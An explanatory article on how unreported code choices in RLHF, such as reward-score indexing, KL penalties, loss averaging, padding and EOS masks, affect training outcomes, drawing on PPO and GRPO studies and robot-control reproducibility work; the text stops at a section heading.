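# Implementation details that determine RLHF outcomes

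## What happens in an RLHF run and where the code decides

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time assigning a probability to every token that could come next. In RLHF, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that the second model scores highly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to story continuations and summaries in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). OpenAI later used it to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's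 about 85% of the time.

A few equations describe RLHF, but the programmer who implements it has to decide many things the equations don't specify, such as what score to give a response that reaches the length limit without ending. Some of these choices change the resulting model.

### The three stages

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train a pretrained model to imitate responses that people wrote. The result is the starting point of the policy, the model that reinforcement learning will change. A frozen copy usually serves as the reference model, from which the policy should not drift too far.

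Next comes the reward model. Labelers see several responses to one prompt and choose the better ones, and the developers train a model to give a response a single score by minimizing the preference loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over comparisons. The model predicts a 50% chance that the labeler prefers $y_w$ when the scores are equal, and an 88% chance when $y_w$ scores 2 points higher. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's work on summaries of Reddit posts, used this raw score as the reward for the next stage.

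The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. The InstructGPT developers shifted the scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero. Such a shift matters when a program uses learned scores alongside a hand-picked one, such as the −1 that some programs give a response without an ending.

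The way comparisons are batched also affects the reward model. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping each prompt's pairs together as one batch element prevented the overfitting. Copying a loss function from a paper can also introduce a bug. Ziegler and colleagues omit the minus sign from theirs, so minimizing it as printed would train the reward model to score the labelers' choices lowest.

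The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy should earn a high score without moving far from the reference model, so the quantity to maximize is

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives the whole response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This KL penalty keeps the policy among texts that the reward model can judge, because a learned score means little for text unlike anything the labelers compared.

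### One response through the loop

The reinforcement learning stage repeatedly samples responses, scores them, computes log-probabilities, computes advantages, and updates the policy. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's summarization work and prints one response from a one-billion-parameter policy, along with the reward model's output at every token. The response is a summary that begins "Been with GF for" and ends "leave me alone?", followed by the end-of-sequence (EOS) token that closes a response. This section uses that response as its example, with invented numbers where the paper gives none.

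**Sampling.** The equation for this step is $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$, a draw from the policy. The programmer must also choose a temperature (which controls how random the draw is), a length limit, and a way to fit prompts of unequal length into one rectangular batch. Huang and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and always drew 53 tokens, even past an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, then replaced everything after the first EOS token with padding. The equation also doesn't specify how to handle a response that reaches the length limit without an EOS token.

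**Scoring.** The formula has one score, $r_\phi(x,y)$, but the network outputs a number at every position. For this response it gives −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token. Only the last number is valid, because training adjusted the output only at that position. The code therefore has to find that position, and Huang and colleagues do this by locating the first padding token and stepping back one. An index one position too early returns 0.24 without an error message.

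**Log-probabilities.** The program now needs the log-probability of each sampled token under the policy and under the reference model. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual algorithm for this stage, works token by token, so implementations spread the reward over the response:

$$r_t = \mathbf{1}[t=T]\; r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

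The token $y_t$ is the one at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, $T$ is the last position, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the time it produced the response. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, so the score is added only at the last token. Suppose the policy gave "GF" a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gave it 0.20. With $\beta = 0.05$, the deduction is $0.05 \times \log 1.5$, or about 0.02. Over 53 such tokens, the total deduction would be 1.07, which is more than the score of 0.65. The total therefore depends on whether the sum includes padding tokens. It also depends on which software supplies the log-probabilities, since the program that generates text and the program that trains on it may compute slightly different values.

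**Advantages.** An advantage measures how much better a token or response did than a baseline expected. PPO trains a value model $V$ that predicts, from the text so far, the reward still to come, and combines its errors:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The error $\delta_t$ is positive when things went better than predicted at position $t$. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, and $\lambda$ sets how much later errors count toward earlier tokens. At the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, the error at the 53rd token counts toward the first with a weight of 0.07. The programmer decides how to initialize $V$, whether to rescale rewards or advantages across the batch, and what $V_{T+1}$ should be. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets $V_{T+1}$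 to zero after a true ending and to the value model's own prediction after a cut-off, so the code must distinguish the two.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the value model. It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and gives every token of response $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the response's reward, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's $G$ rewards. If the example's score of 0.65 sat in a group with −0.35, 1.65 and 0.05, the mean would be 0.5. Dividing the squared deviations by $G$ to get the standard deviation gives the example an advantage of 0.20; dividing by $G-1$ gives 0.17. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, writes only "std" for $\sigma_R$. With the 64 responses per question of that work the difference falls below 1%, but many runs use smaller groups.

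GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, and *DeepSeekMath* estimates it per token as $u - \log u - 1$, with $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. For "GF" this gives 0.07, while the plain log ratio $-\log u$ gives 0.41. The two estimates have the same average over the policy's own samples, but they affect updates differently because PPO's penalty stays fixed after sampling and passes through the advantages, while GRPO's changes with the policy at every step.

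**Updating.** Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize the clipped objective

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The probability ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1 and moves as the policy changes. If an update raises the probability of "GF" from 0.30 to 0.39, the ratio is 1.3. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the clip caps the term at $1.2\,\hat{A}_t$, and the token contributes no gradient. With a negative advantage, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient remains and pushes the probability back down. This requires several updates per batch. Huang and colleagues pass over each batch four times. *DeepSeekMath* makes a single update per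 batch, so the ratio stays at 1 and the clip has no effect unless two computations of the same log-probability disagree.

The code must also settle how to compute the average $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$. Schulman and colleagues define it as the empirical average over a finite batch of samples. Their algorithm collects segments of equal length from simulated robots and Atari games, which leaves little doubt about what to average. In RLHF, responses differ in length, so the code can either average over all tokens in a batch, which gives an 80-token response four times the weight of a 20-token one, or average within each response first, which gives them equal weight.

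### Algorithm, hyperparameter, detail

An algorithm is the rule given by the equations, such as the clipped objective or the group-relative advantage. A hyperparameter is a number that the rule needs and that papers normally report, such as $\beta = 0.05$ or $\epsilon = 0.2$. An unreported implementation detail is a decision that a reader can learn only from the code, such as which position the program reads the score from. Bugs are different from unreported details, though the two can look alike from outside. At OpenAI, a code change once flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and Ziegler and colleagues woke to find that the model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

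What belongs in each of these categories changes over time, as loss averaging shows. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide the loss by response length, although the PPO objective does not. The paper suggests that this habit may come from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. GRPO also included the division in its published formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed dividing by a constant instead, as part of a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO. Another variant, DAPO, averages over all tokens in the group, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on automatically checked answers, includes that average in its published objective. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised, now has a separate heading for methods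 without length normalization.

The name of an averaging option does not fully determine what the code computes. *Gazal-R1* (2025) trains a medical model on a hand-built composite reward and specifies token averaging, but its code counts tokens only within the local batch. The loss therefore varies slightly with the local batch size even when the effective batch size stays the same.

### What counts as an outcome

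Whether a detail changes the outcome depends on what one measures. During training, developers usually track the reward, the KL divergence from the reference model and the response length. Afterwards, they may report accuracy on a benchmark or a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which people or a judge model prefer the policy's response. Another outcome is stability, which includes whether training collapses and whether runs with different random seeds give similar results.

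These measures can disagree. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports that, in summarization runs against a reward model, removing the KL penalty raised the output length from 51 to 220 and lowered the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 58% to 42%. Two of Huang and colleagues' billion-parameter runs reached a higher reward, even after the KL deduction, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These runs would have looked best on the reward curve alone, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy had started running words together without spaces. For InstructGPT, PPO training lowered scores on public language benchmarks, and the remedy, mixing in updates on pretraining text, made little difference to labelers' preferences.

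Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, they therefore adjusted $\beta$ automatically to reach a target divergence, so that they could compare policies at the same distance from the reference model.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and repeating

The terms for checking published results are used inconsistently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped its earlier definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". A result now counts as reproduced when another team obtains it with the original team's materials, and as replicated when the other team builds its own. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) follows that usage. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) instead reserves "replicable"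 for work on different data and calls a result "robust" if it holds when the code is reimplemented.

Researchers can rerun a study, rebuild it, or repeat its finding on new models. Rerunning means executing the original code on the original data. This keeps every unreported detail, so it can confirm a number without revealing which details the number depends on. It is also often impossible. For example, the code that OpenAI released in 2019 works only with a 124-million-parameter model, while the main experiments used one with 774 million parameters. Rebuilding means writing new code from the published description, which exposes the unreported details because the second programmer has to decide each of them again. Repeating a finding on new models tests whether it holds beyond the original setting, and a failure then has more possible causes, including the code.

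Actual projects mix these. Huang and colleagues wrote new code, used a different family of models (Pythia) and changed the learning rate. They could not match OpenAI's exact figures, so they looked for the same pattern, in which larger models give better summaries. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) calls the two standards outcome reproducibility, which requires the same or similar results, and interpretation reproducibility, which requires only the same conclusion.

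Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 also uses a different reward, because it comes from training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and there is no reward model. This evidence applies to RLHF only where the mechanism does not depend on the source of the reward. Loss averaging does not, since dividing an advantage by the response length shrinks it by the same factor whatever produced the score. Reading the score at the EOS token does depend on the source, because an answer checker does not produce its score at a token position. The KL penalty does too. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops it because a rule-based check removes the concern about distributional shift, but that concern remains with a reward model learned from human comparisons. GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly depends on the source. When rewards are only 0 or 1, all the responses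 in a group often get the same reward and the standard deviation is zero, so *Reasoning Curriculum* filters those groups out. Learned scores seldom tie exactly. Even where a mechanism carries over, the size of its effect may not, since length can vary far less among 53-token summaries than among mathematical solutions of several thousand tokens.

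## How deep reinforcement learning for control exposed the effect of code details

Researchers first learned how to show that a code detail matters by experimenting with simulated robots and video games. In these tasks the simulator computes the reward, so there is no reward model, and each run takes little enough compute that one study can train hundreds or thousands of agents. Most of the evidence comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator with tasks such as Hopper (a one-legged robot), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah and Humanoid. An agent's score is the total reward it collects in one episode, and the scale differs from task to task.

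### Seeds and codebases

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested PPO and three other algorithms, changing one setting at a time and running each configuration with five random seeds. On HalfCheetah, PPO scored 2,201 when the policy network had two layers of 64 units, and −1,180 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. On Hopper, the larger network lowered the score from 2,790 to 61. Replacing the small network's tanh activation function with ReLU raised the HalfCheetah score to 2,971, but both averages had standard errors above 300, so five seeds are too few to tell whether the gain was real.

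They also compared three codebases for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, using the same hyperparameters in each. On HalfCheetah, the original TRPO code scored 1,939, the version in the rllab library scored 834, and the version in Baselines, OpenAI's public collection of algorithms, scored 205. On Hopper, the Baselines version scored slightly higher than the original.

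Such differences mean little unless they exceed the variation between runs of the same code. To measure this variation, Henderson and colleagues ran one TRPO configuration on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed so much that a t-test, which estimates how often chance would produce such a gap, gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some splits are bound to show a large gap. But a researcher who runs only five seeds has one group and can't tell whether its results are unusually good by chance. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

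On HalfCheetah, the gap between the best and worst codebases' TRPO scores is about six times its standard error, so random seeds alone probably don't explain it. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) notes that Henderson and colleagues did not investigate which details in the codebases made the scores diverge.

### Crossing two algorithms with one set of extras

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the responsible details. They compared the PPO code in OpenAI Baselines with the PPO paper and listed nine "code-level optimizations" that the paper omits or barely mentions:

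- The code divides rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of past rewards, then clips them to a fixed range.
- It normalizes observations (the robot's sensor readings) to zero mean and unit variance, then clips them too.
- It initializes the networks with orthogonal weight matrices, scaled differently from layer to layer, and uses tanh between layers.
- It sometimes lowers the learning rate of the Adam optimizer as training proceeds, which is called annealing.
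- It shrinks any gradient whose overall norm exceeds 0.5.
- It clips the value model's loss.

The last item replaces the ordinary squared error with

$$L^V = \max\Big[(V_\theta - V_{\text{targ}})^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V_\theta, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - V_{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction before the update and $V_{\text{targ}}$ the target. Suppose the old prediction is 1.0, the target 2.0 and $\epsilon$ 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 1.2, the clipped error is the larger of the two and no longer changes with $\theta$, so the gradient disappears. The value model can then move only a limited distance in each round.

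Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to run a full ablation on only four of the nine components: value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and annealing. They trained agents with all 16 on/off combinations on Humanoid and Walker2d, choosing the best learning rate for each combination and using five seeds. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each had a significant effect, and the highest scores required all three. Value clipping showed no such benefit.

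The next experiment asked whether these extras explain why PPO scores higher than TRPO. Both algorithms try to keep each new policy close to the last one. PPO clips the probability ratio, while TRPO solves a constrained problem,

$$\max_\theta\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\rho_t \hat{A}_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta$$

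with $\delta$ as the largest average KL divergence allowed between successive policies. The usual comparison sets PPO with the extras against TRPO without them, so it changes two things at once. Engstrom and colleagues filled in the two missing combinations by stripping the extras from PPO and adding them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each average.

| Task | TRPO, no extras | PPO, no extras | TRPO with extras | PPO with extras |
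|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

On Hopper, PPO with extras leads plain TRPO by 470 points. Adding the extras to TRPO gains 423 points, and then switching to PPO gains the other 47. In the opposite order, the switch gains 99 and the extras 371. The extras account for 79% to 90% of the lead, depending on the order. Their share is 52% to 111% on Walker2d and 60% to 202% on Humanoid, where a share above 100% means that the switch to PPO itself lowered the score. In all three tasks, the extras account for more than half of the lead in either order. This is much stronger evidence than a gap between two codebases, because the experimenters added and removed the extras while keeping the algorithm fixed.

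The choice of algorithm still had an effect. With extras, TRPO beat PPO on Humanoid by 224 points, and the 95% confidence intervals don't come close to overlapping. Unequal tuning may explain part of this gap. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO and let its KL limit change during training, but used the standard Baselines configuration for PPO.

They also removed PPO's clip and searched for the best extras to use with the unclipped version. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, beating clipped PPO without extras on every task, though the intervals overlap on Walker2d. The policy learning rates selected in the search were between an eighth and a fifth of those for standard PPO, so smaller steps may have partly substituted for the clip.

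### How far each update moves the policy

The clip can't limit the first gradient step of an update, because every probability ratio still equals 1. How far the policy moves on that step depends on the gradient and the optimizer. Engstrom and colleagues found that on Humanoid the largest ratio in a batch regularly exceeded $1+\epsilon$, with or without the extras. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small in both versions, but it drifted upward during training without the extras, whereas with them it peaked about halfway and then fell.

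Annealing the learning rate would produce such a decline because it shrinks the steps, but this experiment switched all the extras together, so it can't isolate annealing's effect. Henderson and colleagues also found that the KL divergence of PPO's updates was on average 33.5 times as high with the larger network as with the small one. A developer who reads only the clipped objective would expect the same $\epsilon$ to keep the new policy about equally close to the previous one with either network.

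### A comparison with a different winner

In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) proposed a new algorithm and compared it with TRPO and PPO, again with and without extras. They concluded that TRPO consistently outperforms PPO in both conditions. Their scores after 10 million steps, averaged over five seeds, mostly support this.

| Task | TRPO, no extras | PPO, no extras | TRPO with extras | PPO with extras |
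|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,382 | 1,281 | 1,979 | 2,051 |
| Walker2d | 2,454 | 424 | 4,473 | 1,490 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,726 | 617 | 3,751 | 2,041 |
| Ant | 1,716 | −40 | 4,682 | 59 |
| Humanoid | 449 | 448 | 4,414 | 529 |
| HumanoidStandup | 100,408 | 96,068 | 149,847 | 97,223 |

There are two exceptions. The algorithms tie on Humanoid without extras, and PPO is slightly ahead on Hopper with them, well within the uncertainty.

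Tomar and colleagues say their result reinforces that of Engstrom and colleagues, and both studies undercut the belief that the clipped objective made PPO the better algorithm. But the results differ on whether switching algorithms or adding extras has the larger effect. Engstrom and colleagues compare the largest change from each, and in their data the change from adding extras is larger on all three tasks. By the same measure, the change from switching algorithms is larger on four of the six tasks in the table above.

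Several differences in procedure could explain this. Engstrom and colleagues searched for good hyperparameters for every variant, while Tomar and colleagues gave PPO the values from the original paper. Tomar and colleagues also counted different details as extras. They set the advantage parameter $\lambda$ to 1 in their stripped-down versions, while Engstrom and colleagues kept it at 0.95. Training length also mattered. On Ant, PPO and TRPO both scored near 1,000 after one million steps, but then PPO declined while TRPO kept improving, so a shorter experiment would have shown a tie.

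Engstrom and colleagues give the more reliable explanation of why PPO usually outperforms TRPO, because they tuned each variant and trained far more agents. Tomar and colleagues show that the ranking can reverse when the tuning and length of training change.

### Testing fifty choices together

Testing every combination is feasible for two algorithms and one bundle of extras, but not for dozens of separate details. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) put more than 50 choices into a single program and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They first confirmed that the program performed much like the published PPO when every choice matched OpenAI Baselines.

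Andrychowicz and colleagues sorted the implementation choices into eight groups, with the learning rate included in every group. They randomized the choices within one group at a time and kept the rest at good values. Varying only one choice at a time can mislead because choices interact. The best minibatch size, for example, depends on the learning rate. Randomizing every choice at once doesn't work either, because nearly every combination contains a setting that prevents learning. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a developer could expect after trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

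The largest surprise was how much the starting policy mattered, since papers rarely mention it. Giving the policy network's last layer smaller initial weights makes the robot's first actions hardly depend on what it observes, and this change alone raised the Humanoid score by 66%. Normalizing observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. Normalizing the value model's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. A test on only one task could therefore have suggested either that it helps or that it hurts.

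Other details helped less than their use in standard code would suggest. Value clipping lowered scores at every threshold. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch made little difference, nor did changing Adam's epsilon, a small constant that keeps the optimizer from dividing by a number near zero. Annealing the learning rate gave very small gains except on Ant, where scores rose by 15%. The effect of annealing was weaker than Engstrom and colleagues found, perhaps because Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the other groups of choices at competitive settings.

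### Matching learning curves

Other researchers have checked their understanding of a program by rebuilding it until its training curves match the original's. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) does this for the PPO code in OpenAI Baselines. It lists 13 core details, 9 for Atari games, 9 for robot control, 5 for networks with memory, and 1 for actions made of several discrete parts, and links each to its line of code.

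Researchers reimplementing PPO first had to decide which version of OpenAI's code counted as the original. On the Atari game Breakout, the first release scored about 275, a 2018 revision 114, and the final 2020 version 409. They chose the 2020 version and compared their program with it on three environments for each category except the core one, with three seeds each. The scores, policy losses and value losses all matched closely. To get this match, they had to copy a behavior they considered wrong. When a game or task reaches its time limit, the official code treats the cutoff as a true ending and ignores any reward that could have followed. They also had to set Adam's epsilon to $10^{-5}$, a value that the PPO paper doesn't mention and the official program doesn't let users change.

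Such a match shows that a list of details is sufficient to reproduce the results, but not which details are necessary, and with three seeds a small discrepancy could go unnoticed. More sensitive checks compare the two programs before random differences build up during the run. The ICLR Blog Track post recommends giving both programs the same seed and comparing observations, actions and value predictions in turn until something differs. This method exposed a bug in the rebuilders' own code. The post also recommends checking that every probability ratio equals 1 on the first minibatch of the first pass. If any ratio doesn't equal 1, the program has failed to reconstruct the probabilities with which it sampled the actions.

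### What passed into language-model code

In 2023, Huang and colleagues examined the code for OpenAI's 2019 work on language models and found several of these details in it. The code clips the value loss as Baselines does, although neither of the robot studies that tested value clipping found a benefit. It whitens advantages within each minibatch, shifting their mean to zero. It also whitens rewards but leaves their mean unchanged, which serves a purpose similar to the reward scaling in Baselines. It anneals the learning rate to zero for both the reward model and the policy. The code also uses the Adam optimizer, whose epsilon value made no difference on the robot tasks, but the difference in how TensorFlow and PyTorch apply epsilon noticeably changed early RLHF updates.

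Many of the other details have no counterpart in RLHF. A language model reads and outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the code doesn't need to normalize or clip sensor readings, skip, shrink or stack game frames, or handle actions outside a robot's range. The initialization that helped so much on Humanoid doesn't transfer either, because the policy starts as a trained language model, and shrinking its last layer would discard much of what it has learned. Only the new output layer that predicts values needs initial weights, which OpenAI set to zero.

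Time limits in robot control correspond to limits on response length in language-model training, but the robot evidence about them is a poor guide to RLHF. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that handling cut-off episodes correctly made no difference, and suggested that this was because their limit of 1,000 steps was high. Language-model runs often set limits that many responses reach.

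## Padding, end-of-sequence tokens and masks

Prompts and responses vary in length, so an RLHF program has to truncate or pad them to fit rectangular arrays and track which entries are real text. Mistakes here rarely stop the program, but they change what the model reads, which tokens the loss covers, or where the score comes from.

### From a post to a row of tokens

In the summarization task, the program first formats each Reddit post as the subreddit, the title, the post, and then "TL;DR:", which cues the model to begin a summary. In their 2024 reproduction, Huang and colleagues leave no space after that colon and start every response with a space instead. Tokenizers like GPT-2's join a space to the word after it, so " long" is normally a single token. If the prompt ended in a space, the model would have to continue from a separate space token, which rarely comes before a word in its training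 text.

The prompt is limited to 512 tokens. If it is longer, the program finds the last line break in the post and deletes the paragraph after it. In one example, this shortens a prompt from 519 tokens to 449. Cutting the prompt off at 512 would have removed only seven tokens, but they included "TL;DR:", the model's cue to write a summary. OpenAI's 2019 code did cut prompts off at the limit, which does less harm when the task is to continue a passage from a book, because a model can continue from any point.

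For generation, the program pads shorter prompts on the left. Each new token is added at the right end of the row, so the prompt's last token must be there for the model to continue from it. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training use complete responses, so the program joins the prompt and response, appends an EOS token and pads on the right. A language model computes each position from that position and earlier ones, so padding at the end can't affect the text before it. In the reinforcement learning stage, a row contains a prompt padded on the left to 512 tokens, then 53 response positions with padding after the EOS token.

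Tokenizers in the transformers library pad on the right by default, which is wrong for batched generation. *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, a change to the library, makes its text-generation pipeline pad on the left automatically. Code that calls the generation function directly must still set the padding side.

### Why padding can leave the output unchanged

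In 2023, Huang and colleagues used the text "usually, he would" as a small GPT-2 example. The prompt is the single token "usually", padded to three positions, and the response is the comma, "he" and "would". OpenAI's 2019 code put the padding between the prompt and the response, while the PyTorch version puts it before the prompt. The last row for each layout gives the first of the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities for the next token.

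| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's layout** | usually | padding | padding | , | he | would |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First logit | −35.29 | −35.29 | −35.29 | −111.30 | −111.52 | −122.70 |
| **Padding on the left** | padding | padding | usually | , | he | would |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
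| First logit | −26.94 | −27.17 | −35.29 | −111.30 | −111.52 | −122.70 |

The real tokens get the same logits in both layouts. Padding could influence them in two ways, and the program has to block both. The first is attention, through which each token collects information from itself and the tokens before it. With a mask, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{m_j\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} m_k\, e^{s_{ik}}}$$

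where $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, and $m_j$ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. A padding token drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, so real tokens collect information only from other real tokens.

The second is the position number. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. If the program simply numbered the columns from zero, "usually" would get the vector for position 2 in the left-padded layout instead of the one for position 0. The program therefore gives each token the number of real tokens before it:

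$$p_i = \sum_{j<i} m_j$$

The four real tokens then get the numbers 0 to 3 in both layouts. Their input vectors and attention weights match, so the model computes the same result for them in every layer.

OpenAI's layout needs an extra step because the output at each position predicts the next token, and the position before the comma holds padding. As the table shows, the padding positions repeat the logits from "usually", so the prediction for the comma is still correct. The left-padded layout doesn't need this step because the last real prompt token is already next to the response.

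Correcting the position numbers twice also causes problems. The generation function in the transformers library already adjusts them, and according to a comment in the PyTorch code, generation collapsed when the program also passed its own.

Once masks and positions are right, the padding side hardly matters. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models with padding on the right but had to score left-padded prompts during PPO. For the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, switching sides changed the average score on the fine-tuning data by about 0.0005, compared with a standard deviation of about 1.9 in its scores. An average can hide larger differences that cancel out, so comparing individual scores is useful too. A script by vwxyzjn, the GitHub account that hosts the reproduction's code, scores the same four summaries with each kind of padding, then scores two of them in a smaller batch.

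Such a comparison can also expose bugs in the library. *Fix mask slicing for models with HybridCache* (Cyrilvallez, 2025) repaired transformers code that sliced the mask incorrectly when a sequence grew longer than the sliding window, the stretch of recent tokens that some layers attend to. The affected models generated garbage when the batch contained padding.

atbolsh, in *Bug Report* (2026), documents a narrower fault in Gemma 4, a Google model that also reads images. Padding a prompt with an image from 282 to 289 tokens moved one logit by 40, while 12 other amounts of padding moved none by more than about 0.7. The fault appears when the padded length is one more than a multiple of 32. Text-only prompts were unaffected, and Google reproduced the problem. A developer could easily miss it, because the model still wrote fluent text about the image. It merely listed colored rectangles instead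 of answering in a sentence.

### Using EOS as the padding token

GPT-2 has no padding token because it was pretrained on full-length chunks of text, made by joining documents with EOS tokens between them and cutting up the result. Many programmers therefore pad with EOS. Huang and colleagues advise against this because it can prevent the model from learning to stop generating.

The problem starts in supervised fine-tuning, where the loss for one response is

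$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The mask $m_t$ selects the tokens to learn from. For a response of three words, an EOS token and two padding tokens, the mask should be 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so that the model learns the three words and the EOS token. Many programs build the mask by comparing each token's ID with the padding ID and setting every match to zero. If EOS and padding share an ID, the real EOS token matches too, and the mask becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

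The loss then has no term that raises the probability of EOS after a finished response. The remaining terms lower the probability of EOS at earlier positions, because raising the probability of the correct token takes probability away from every other token.

Padding and end-of-sequence tokens can share an ID without affecting this loss if the program builds the mask from known lengths. *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization* (jybsuper, 2025), which describes work on the reinforcement learning library verl, gives an example with five prompt tokens and three response tokens. The program marks all eight for attention and the last three for the loss before adding two padding tokens with zeros in both masks. The last response token therefore stays in the loss whatever ID the padding has.

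Huang and colleagues report that a model trained with the faulty mask often doesn't stop generating. Its response length should therefore start at the length limit, before reinforcement learning has changed anything. If responses grow because the reward model scores long answers higher, the length starts lower and climbs. A penalty for a missing EOS token may shorten responses later, but only after the policy has sampled some endings. If the reinforcement learning code builds its mask with the same comparison, the update also skips those EOS tokens.

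Developers can catch the fault before training by counting the EOS tokens that the fine-tuning loss covers in one batch. If each example contains one complete response, the count should equal the number of examples.

### Where the program reads the reward

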